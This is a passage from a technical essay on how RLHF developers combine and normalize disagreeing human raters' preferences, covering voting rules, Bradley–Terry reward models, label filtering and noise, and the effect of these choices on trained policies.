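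Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, argue for equalizing variance instead. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they consider their arguments relevant to comparisons between people too. They want to give everyone "equal say", and they think range normalization fails to do this because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores. Suppose one rater scores five outputs 0 and five 100, while another scores one output 0, one 100 and the other eight 50. Both have a range of 100, but the average gap between two outputs is 56 points for the first rater and 20 for the second. Scaling the second rater's scores to match the first's variance would raise the second rater's average gap to 45 points.

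They offer two formal arguments for equalizing variance. The first is based on distance. A rater who gives every output the same score has no influence on the choice, so if we treat a rater's scores as coordinates in space, we can measure the rater's influence by the distance to the nearest set of identical scores. The ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation. The second argument is based on voting power, measured by how much the expected outcome improves, by a rater's own standards, when that rater gets slightly more weight. Equalizing variance makes this improvement the same for everyone.

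Both arguments depend on how we define "say". Measuring distance by the largest single difference leads to range normalization. Counting only the chance of changing the outcome, not how much the change matters, leads to equalizing the average gap between two outputs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalization because it follows from what they see as the most natural version of each argument, but they call their conclusion tentative.

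### What pooled comparisons equalize

Many developers never choose between these rules. They pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, which is a form of rank counting. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture, the fitted rewards put outputs in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an output by how often people prefer it to the alternatives.

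Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the Bradley–Terry loss is as small as possible, every output y satisfies

average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over the other outputs y′ = average share of raters who prefer y to y′

The left side rises with the reward for y, so the output with the higher average win rate always has the higher reward. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and every output has a separate reward.

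Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count equals an output's average percentile across raters. So if every rater judges every output, pooling their comparisons ranks the outputs in the same order as the averaged percentiles in ReasonEdit. A developer who converts ratings to comparisons to avoid choosing a normalization is therefore, in effect, normalizing by percentile.

An output that most raters prefer can lose under this rule. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three outputs in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

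| | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | | 40 |

A beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40, but B gets the most votes in total. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's. It therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

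B's win is defensible, because nobody ranks B last and 40 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favors compromises over polarizing outputs, and note the usual complaint that it rewards blandness. If the developer first replaces the votes on each pair with a single majority label, the fitted model ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win, and A comes first instead.

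Voting rules that use only rankings and treat every voter identically can still produce different winners from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules each produce a different winner.

Real reward models also depart from the theorem because they use the same parameters to score all outputs. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one output above another even when every rater prefers the second, which the Borda count cannot do. This restricted model is a simplification, since developers usually train the features too.

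### When some raters supply more comparisons

Pooling gives each comparison equal weight, so a rater's influence grows with the number of comparisons they supply. Suppose 10 people judge 100 pairs each and 90 people judge 10 pairs each. The first 10 supply 1,000 of the 1,900 comparisons. If they share a preference and the other 90 have the opposite one, the reward model learns the preference of the 10. Rankings can add to the imbalance, since longer rankings contain many more comparisons.

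The developer can instead divide the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its rater supplied, which gives every rater the same total weight. This adds noise, because comparisons from less active raters count ten times as much as the others. The 1,900 comparisons would be about as informative as 1,100 equally weighted ones, by a standard approximation.

Giving every rater the same total weight also lets someone cheat by splitting the same work between two accounts, which doubles their influence. Under plain pooling, a second account would gain them nothing. Conitzer and colleagues note that resistance to duplicate accounts matters in online votes.

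If the raters don't represent the people who will use the model or be affected by it, giving every rater equal weight still leaves some of those people underrepresented. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters with methods that organizers of citizens' assemblies use to select representative members.

### Should other outputs affect the result?

Every rule except the raw mean can rank A and B differently when the developer adds or removes another output. Suppose all four raters in the ratings table also give 0 to D, a gibberish output.

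| Rule | Winner without D | Winner with D | A's score with D | B's score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | A | A | 65 | 54 |
| Range normalization | B | A | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Variance normalization | B | A | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Rank counting | B | B | 9 | 10 |

Adding D reverses two of the results, even though nobody prefers D to A or B. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow raised this objection to range normalization in 1951.

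Rank counting has the same weakness, although D doesn't expose it. In the example with 100 raters, C could be a copy of B with a small mistake, which everyone would rank just below B. A beats B by 60 votes to 40 when C is left out, but B wins when C is included. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so the number of versions in the dataset can affect the rewards.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose giving less weight to outputs that closely resemble others. They prove that adding a near-copy then barely changes the rewards, as long as people's preferences change little between similar outputs. That condition fails here, because everyone prefers B to C. Even if B and C together had only as much weight as A, B would still narrowly win.

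Arrow proved that if a rule uses only rankings, always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of outputs without regard to the others, it must copy one person's ranking. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule that doesn't copy one person's ranking has to let other outputs affect how it ranks a pair.

That can also be an advantage. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) discusses a choice between two options for five children. Under the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we consider only these two options, range normalization favors the first by four to one. If we also include imaginable options in which each of the other children dies, one extra toy is worth almost nothing on their scales, and the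 second option wins easily. Similarly, D gives us reason to think that a 10-point preference between A and B is small.

Normalizing ratings requires choosing which outputs to include when calculating a rater's range or standard deviation. Suppose a rater scores two replies to a greeting 70 and 72, and two answers to a medical question 10 and 95. Normalizing each prompt separately makes both preferences equally strong. Normalizing by range across both prompts gives the first a strength of 0.02 and the second a strength of 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor the broader approach because it allows some decisions to matter more than others. They also prove that normalizing each decision separately can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. But the broader approach is fair only if raters judge similar mixtures of outputs, or if their scales come from a shared calibration set.

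### Mild views and high stakes

Normalizing across many prompts shows which of a rater's preferences are strongest, but not whether the outcome matters more to one rater than to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 for each of the 80% of users who don't need it and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out.

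Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the raters' average reward from comparisons to within a fixed error, even with two raters, two outputs and unlimited comparisons. Halpern and colleagues suggest collecting other evidence, such as how long people take to choose, which may indicate how strong their preferences are. However, paid raters can manipulate those times.

Asking people directly how much is at stake gives them a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the first rater reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what that rater wants. Exaggerating would not change the median, which is 6 either way. But a median would not help the low-income students, because it ignores how far the minority's scores are from the majority's.

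One argument for normalization is that it stops people from overwhelming others by reporting enormous utilities (*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, 2019). People can still misreport the order of their preferences. In the example with 100 raters, A would win the Borda count if 21 of the 60 people who prefer A falsely ranked C above B. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who rate their own chatbot might.

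The other argument for normalization is fairness. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, recall the objection that if a rich person and a poor person each gamble over a dollar, range normalization treats the dollar as equally valuable to both. Defenders reply that a fair decision should treat each person's best outcome as equally important, whether or not the two people benefit equally. On that view, equal weight is a moral choice that measurement can't confirm or refute.

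Even if everyone's utilities were measured in a common unit, there would still be different ways to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare an output that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Adding the utilities ranks the two outputs equally, but multiplying them favors the first. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) also considers judging a policy by its value to the worst-off group.

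### Should experts count for more?

Equal weight is a norm from democratic voting, and Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether it should apply to AI feedback. Some raters have more experience, and raters who influence one another don't provide independent evidence. A chemist's opinion should probably outweigh several guesses about whether instructions for mixing two cleaning products are safe, but not about whether a joke is too rude.

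A single overall preference mixes these two kinds of question. Conitzer and colleagues outline an alternative in which people judge outputs against a fixed list of principles. The system learns a separate rating for each principle and then learns how to combine them. A developer could give chemists more weight on safety and everyone equal weight on tone. But combining ratings across principles, like combining them across voters, requires a common unit, because the developer would have to decide how much safety is worth a given improvement in tone.

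## How far do these choices change the reward model?

In the translation experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues, dropping half the raters barely changed the reward model. Most other experiments filter comparisons rather than raters. Their results conflict on whether close calls belong in the training data. Pair accuracy, the usual measure, leaves out much of what changes.

### Clear-cut pairs or a mixture?

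Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected at OpenAI. Among the pairs with many votes, one split 11 to 11 and another 22 to 0. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a mixture of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons.

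The mixed set gave the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set gave by far the least accurate. The researchers also compared the rewards with experts' scores for news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
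| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Selecting for agreement therefore changed which qualities the model rewarded. Among the models, the high-agreement one correlated best with factual consistency, and the mixed one correlated best with coherence and relevance. But the mixed set was not better overall, since its four correlations average 0.57, the same as the high-agreement set's and below the random set's 0.63. The mixed set's lead in accuracy may also be partly due to the test, because randomly chosen test pairs contain a mixture of agreement levels too.

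Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a reward model on about 120,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, and calculated the absolute difference between the two rewards in each pair. They then trained new reward models on the 40% to 90% of pairs with the largest differences, and on random samples of the same sizes.

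| | Gooding and Mansoor | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summaries | Helpful and harmless chatbot answers |
| What the researchers varied | Agreement between people | Reward gap in an earlier reward model |
| Judgments per pair | Several | One |
| Training pairs | 2,000 in every set | About 48,000 to 120,000 |
| Size of reward model | 13 billion parameters | 3 or 7 billion |

On 1,000 test pairs, reward models trained on Lin and colleagues' filtered samples had similar accuracy to those trained on random samples. The filtered models did have higher "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a model gives to the answer people preferred. This measure depends on the size of the gap between the two answers' rewards. If a model's rewards favor the preferred answer by 1 on two pairs and the rejected answer by 1 on a third, its calibrated accuracy is 58%. Doubling every reward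 raises that to 63%, although the model still gets two pairs out of three right. The main evidence for the filter comes from the policies, which the next section covers.

Their theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks. They reason that a single recorded choice misrepresents the true split of opinion, and that the resulting error in the loss is smaller when preferences are strong and similar in strength. But the derivation treats the split and the reward gap as independent, although Lin and colleagues define one from the other. Without that assumption, the error for one pair is

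gap · (1 − σ(gap))

This is zero for a tied pair, because both possible labels have the same loss. It peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and then shrinks, so pairs with moderate preferences would cause the largest errors.

The two experiments vary different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. To check whether reward gaps predict agreement, Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs 12 times each, which measures GPT-4's agreement with itself rather than agreement between people. GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, and for less than 40% in the fifth with the smallest.

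Both experiments suggest that pairs with small gaps make poor training data on their own. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, accuracy fell below 50%. It is still unclear whether to include such pairs alongside those with larger gaps.

Other selection rules differ on whether to prefer pairs with large or small gaps. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the pairs with the smallest gaps, but measures the gaps with the implicit rewards of a policy trained with DPO. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) notes that researchers have reported gains from selecting both large explicit gaps and small implicit ones, and that the two measures often conflict on the same pair. A small gap can mean that people disagree, or that the model hasn't yet learned a difference that people see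 easily.

### How reward models treat contested pairs

Whether to keep close calls also depends on why raters disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, including the disputed pairs missing from HelpSteer2's public version. They called a pair contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

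They then read samples of these pairs and identified likely causes. A pair could have several, and the table lists the most common.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
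| Whether a request is safe to answer | 16% | 0% |

Most of these causes are reasonable differences of opinion rather than mistakes. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of about 0.6). For example, two texts in a pair may differ visibly in length even if length didn't decide any rater's choice.

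Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model learned HelpSteer2's combined scores by regression. The average gap between its rewards for the two responses was 1.57 on pairs where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 on contested pairs and 1.34 on pairs where raters had strong and opposite preferences. Training on these rewards would push a policy toward one side of a dispute almost as strongly as toward an answer that everyone prefers.

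Keeping the dissenting judgments didn't solve this. The researchers trained some Bradley–Terry models on the majority's choice and others on every rater's choice, then scored both against all the individual raters' choices.

| Training labels | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detecting contested pairs, MultiPref | Detecting contested pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
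| Every rater's choice | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Every rater's choice, with a spread for each output | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |

With 500 test pairs per dataset, accuracy differences this small could be due to chance. The detection scores measure how well a model separates strongly contested pairs from agreed ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither ordinary model did better than guessing.

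Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap. An even split therefore looks like indifference. The model in the table's last row instead learns a mean reward m and a spread s for each output. In the simplest version of this idea,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

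where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Comparisons alone don't fix the scale of the spreads, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities the same. Fang and colleagues prove that two quality thresholds fix it. Suppose 84% of people would place an output above a threshold of 0 and 50% would place it above a threshold of 1. Its mean is then 1 and its spread is 1. If only 69% would place it above 0, its mean is still 1 but its spread is 2, so opinions about it differ more.

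Existing preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other reward models and AI judges. They report better reward models on four datasets, but the spreads those models learned partly reflect the generated labels and may not show how widely people disagree.

### Why pair accuracy barely moves

Pair accuracy often stays almost the same even after large changes to the labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models were fairly robust to reversing 30% of the labels. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random and 75.7% with half random.

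The Bradley–Terry model explains why. If a share p of people prefer A to B and we reverse a random share s of the labels, the recorded share becomes

(1 − s) · p + s · (1 − p)

With p at 75% and s at 25%, the recorded share preferring A is 62.5%. The reward model still scores A higher, but the reward gap falls from 1.10 to 0.51. With enough data, it keeps ranking A first until s reaches 50%.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels in HH-RLHF and measured how the reward models changed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of a small model, DeBERTa, by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap halved when 16% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 33% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. At 50%, when the labels carry no information, rewards had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. Reward gaps affect the policy, so a developer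 who checks only accuracy could miss a large change. Personal scales are an extreme case because they don't change pair accuracy at all.

Randomly reversing labels is also a poor approximation of excluding raters, because the excluded raters' judgments are not a random sample. Wu compared reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps and the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the large-gap pairs flipped DeBERTa's preference on 23% of pairs, while reversing the small-gap pairs flipped it on 40%, nearly as many as reversing half of all labels at random. Agreement filters mostly affect close calls, so they may change the reward model more than the same amount of random noise would.

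In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), reversing the 20% of labels with the lowest preference strength improved the reward model, which seems to conflict with Wu. The two results may involve different pairs. If strength means the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected one's, the lowest values are negative and probably indicate labeling errors rather than pairs where the two answers are nearly equal.

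### When the test has the same filter

Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a benchmark of 5,211 answer pairs for models that judge text and images. For general questions, three experts compared each pair, and the researchers dropped a pair if all three gave different verdicts or if most called it a tie. During pilot studies, the researchers also revised the instructions so that raters would focus on major errors and ignore ambiguous or subjective issues. The share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

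Filtering pairs by expert agreement makes sense for the many items with a correct answer, but it is riskier for the 654 pairs that test only preference. The rule is fairly mild because it keeps pairs on which two experts outvoted the third, but it still removes some of the hardest disagreements. If a developer filters the training data by the same rule, the reward model is trained and tested on the same kind of easy pair. Its accuracy can then rise even if it predicts fewer people's preferences.

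Suppose four raters judge 100 test pairs. They all agree on 60 pairs and split three to one on the other 40.

| | Model trained on agreed pairs | Model trained on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matches raters on agreed pairs | 90% | 85% |
| Matches the majority on contested pairs | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy if the test has only agreed pairs | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy against every individual judgment | 74% | 79% |

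The first model ranks higher on the filtered test, and the second ranks higher on the full test. Yasunaga and colleagues' benchmark shows how this could happen, but they did not train reward models on filtered data, so their results don't show it happening in practice.

Zhang and colleagues scored their reward models against every individual rater, but they still recommend removing contested pairs from general benchmarks that use AI judges. Among the 50 most divisive prompts in one such benchmark, WildBench, they found that the AI judge preferred the answer that complied whenever raters could reasonably disagree about whether to refuse. Such a benchmark penalizes developers for choosing a cautious policy. A filtered test is fair for measuring general ability, but it can't show whose preferences a reward model has learned.

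Even scoring a model against individual judgments can hide whether its errors fall mostly on one rater. In the example, a model that always predicts the majority's choice reaches 90%, the highest possible score. If the four raters take turns dissenting, the model matches each of them 90% of the time. If the same person always dissents, it matches the other three every time and that person only 60% of the time. Developers would need to report accuracy for each rater to see the difference.

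*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) comes closer to testing how well reward models capture individual preferences. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two answers of similar general quality, one of which better meets a particular user's requirements. Five raters checked the answers against written criteria, so the test measures whether a reward model can apply stated requirements, but not whether it has learned preferences that nobody wrote down.

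### How much can a few judgments matter?

Overall accuracy may be stable while particular rankings depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied leaderboards built by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons between chatbots. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two chatbots, then refitted the model without the most influential votes to confirm the result.

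| Leaderboard | Human votes | Removals that change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, one of the two leading versions of GPT-4 had lost to a chatbot ranked below 40th. Such upsets strongly affect a Bradley–Terry model, and an outlier filter would remove them. The researchers suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions.

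These are worst cases, and removing two random votes would almost never matter. The top-ranked model changed so easily because the top two scores were very close. A neural reward model shares its parameters across all outputs, so the leaderboard figures don't show how many judgments would change it.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect of individual judgments on a neural reward model built on Llama-3-8B. An influence function estimates how the loss on a chosen validation set would change if one training judgment counted slightly more. The researchers looked for the HH-RLHF judgments estimated to most increase the loss on a validation set in which people preferred short, helpful answers. People then rechecked the 100 judgments with the largest estimated increases and 100 random ones.

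| Verdict on the original label | 100 most harmful | 100 random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 47 | 13 |
| Correct | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

The method found many more errors than random checking would. But 38 of the 100 judgments that looked harmful were correct, and dropping all 100 would have discarded those too. A judgment counts as harmful if it worsens predictions on the chosen validation set. If that set contains only one group's preferences, the method can mark another group's honest judgments as harmful.

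Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a less skilled rater who weighed qualities such as correctness and length differently. Using influence scores to correct the second rater's weights raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%, but raised the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%. The study did not trace the reward model to particular people, but a developer with rater IDs could estimate the effect of excluding someone by adding up the influence of all that person's judgments. The estimate would be rough, because influence functions describe the effect of small changes in how much a judgment counts.

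### A shift that many raters share

The studies above start from disagreement between raters or errors in single labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, first released in July 2026) considers an error that raters could share. It suggests that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The argument is analytical, with illustrative numbers, and the paper acknowledges having no direct evidence of such a shift among preference raters.

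Suppose raters make a share f of the judgments under stress, and stress raises the chance of choosing the more validating answer by δ. The recorded preference becomes

p + f · δ

With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53% to 47%, and the reward gap grows from 0 to about 0.12. This gap is small for one pair, but the same shift across all emotional prompts would consistently reward one style of answer.

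Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to detect. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation between judgments within a group is ρ, each group contains less information than n independent people. The authors divide the number of raters by

1 + (n − 1) · ρ

If 1,000 raters fall into groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error on an even split grows from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, so a 3-point shift would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. The correlation doesn't cause or enlarge the shift, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

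Agreement filters would not remove such a bias, because the affected raters would agree with each other. If most of the raters judging emotional prompts were affected, a filter could even remove the unaffected raters. Developers could look for preferences that drift during a work session or change after raters have seen many distressing prompts. The most direct test would compare each rater's preferences with records of the distressing material that rater has seen, but outside researchers don't have access to those records.

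## Do these choices change how the trained model behaves?

Some changes to the rewards never reach the policy, because the training method cancels them. With the penalized objective from the first section, the best policy has

new odds between two outputs = starting odds · e^((r₁ − r₂) / β)

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the reward gap r₁ − r₂ unchanged, so it has no effect. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. With a reward gap of 1 and β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output by e², or about 7.4. Doubling the rewards makes that e⁴, or about 54.6.

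Other methods are unaffected by more kinds of changes to the reward scale. Best-of-n selection, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, depends only on how the rewards rank the answers. GRPO, the algorithm that trained ReasonEdit's policy, usually converts the rewards for each prompt into z-scores by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so shifting or doubling all the rewards has no effect. A developer could also replace each reward with its quantile among the rewards for the starting model's answers to the same prompt, which would also remove the effect of stretching some parts of the scale more than others.

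| Change to the rewards for a prompt | Penalized objective | GRPO with standardized rewards | Quantile rewards | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply by a positive number | Changes the policy | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Stretch some gaps more than others | Changes the policy | Changes the policy | No effect | No effect |
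| Change the order | Changes the policy | Changes the policy | Changes the policy | Changes the choice |

Suppose a reward model learned the averages from the invented ratings table exactly, and the starting model was equally likely to produce A, B or C. The next table shows the best policy under the penalized objective with β = 0.5 and the standardized rewards that GRPO would use.

| Treatment of the ratings | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | GRPO reward, A | GRPO reward, B | GRPO reward, C |
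|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw means | Over 99.9% | Near 0% | Near 0% | 1.16 | 0.12 | −1.28 |
| Z-scores | 38% | 58% | 3% | 0.53 | 0.87 | −1.40 |
| Percentiles | 37% | 44% | 19% | 0.46 | 0.93 | −1.39 |
| Percentiles, then probit | 37% | 57% | 6% | 0.46 | 0.93 | −1.39 |

The last three treatments rank B first. Under the penalized objective, percentiles leave C with a 19% chance only because they span a narrower range than z-scores. GRPO removes nearly all of that difference. The raw means produce a different result under both methods because they rank A first.

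An experiment that compares two normalizations with the same β therefore also varies the strength of training. Tuning β separately for each normalization would be fairer.

### How training enlarges a majority

Excluding raters changes the size of reward gaps even when it leaves the order alone. Because a Bradley–Terry gap is the logarithm of the odds in the votes, the formula for the policy gives

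multiplier = (votes for the first output / votes for the second)^(1/β)

Take the earlier example in which 70 of 100 people prefer one answer and the developer drops 15 of the 30 who disagree.

| Votes | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 4,800 |
| 70 to 15 | 4.7 | 22 | 4.9 million |

With β at 1, an optimal policy that started with even odds produces the two answers in the same proportions as the votes. With β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, it almost never produces the less popular answer, even if the developer keeps every rater. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum but moves in the same direction. Excluding raters therefore affects the policy most clearly when β is large or when the exclusion changes which answer has the majority.

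### Five ways to handle disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same ratings but handled disagreement between raters in five different ways. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot answers on 5-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The prompts were about gender, and an uncensored model wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each answer.

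The researchers used DPO to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in this score compared with the models before training.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity | Estimated number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 | 1,761 |
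| Take the majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| Use one rater per answer | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only answers with full consensus | −0.039 | About 260 |

The paper and its supplement don't give the size of each training set. The last column is an estimate based on the total number of ratings, the number of answers and the share of answers on which raters disagreed (about 85%). DPO trains on pairs of answers, so the number of training examples would differ from the number of labels.

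Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But keeping every rating also supplies about three times as many labels. The one-rater treatment shows how much the number of labels could matter. It uses the same kind of unprocessed ratings, but fewer, and its result is 0.096 worse than keeping every rating, while majority voting is 0.084 worse. Full consensus leaves so little data that its poor result is weak evidence about consensus itself.

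Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, since both use all the raters and produce one label per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity 45% more than majority voting did. But averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either. If three people rate an answer 1, 2 and 5, the rounded average is 3, and the label doesn't show that they disagreed. Majority voting has to pick one of those three scores at random. With about three raters and five possible scores, such ties must be common, which would explain why majority voting did barely better than using a single rater. The experiment is better evidence for using all the information in the ratings than for preserving minority views.

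Toxicity is also a coarse measure of how these choices affect the model. Training on ratings of emotional awareness alone reduced it by about 0.146, as much as training on one toxicity rating per answer. Much of the improvement may come from steering uncensored models away from their worst answers, which almost any sensible feedback would do.

Coarser scales weakened the effect somewhat. Merging the five points into three reduced toxicity by 0.225, and merging them into two reduced it by 0.198. The two-point version dropped neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

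The experiment doesn't test the exclusion of whole raters. Before any training, the researchers removed about a quarter of their recruits, who had failed attention checks, finished in under five minutes or given suspiciously uniform answers, so "every rating" means every rating from the people who remained.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on ratings from different groups, with equal numbers of ratings for the two groups in each contrast.

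| Groups compared | Quality measured | First group's model minus second group's | Difference between the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | −0.035 | Men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | Conservatives had 27% higher odds of giving a higher rating |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | Black raters had 44% higher odds of giving a higher rating |

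All three differences between models are statistically significant, though smaller than most of the differences between ways of handling disagreement. They suggest that the choice of raters can affect what a model writes.

Group-wide leniency is an unlikely explanation, because if every conservative gave every answer one extra point, the order of the answers within that group would stay the same and DPO would learn the same preferences. Differences in leniency between individual raters are harder to rule out. Each person rated five answers drawn at random from more than 1,700, so one person rarely rated two answers to the same prompt. If the researchers paired answers to the same prompt, most pairs would combine scores from different people, and differences in their leniency would not cancel out.

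The group datasets were also small. The 138 Black raters gave five answers each, so each model in that contrast learned from at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Two random samples of that size from the same group could also produce different models. Training a model on each half of a single group would show how large such differences usually are.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge which model was more emotionally aware. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its judgments about 85% of the time. But the researchers did not ask conservatives or Black raters to judge the models trained on their own group's ratings. Those raters might have found these models more emotionally aware than the others.

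### Does weighting raters by reliability improve the policy?

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO). RGPO uses the Dawid–Skene algorithm to estimate each rater's reliability and decide whether the first answer is better, the second is better or the two are tied. It drops the ties and weights each remaining pair by how strongly reliable raters agree.

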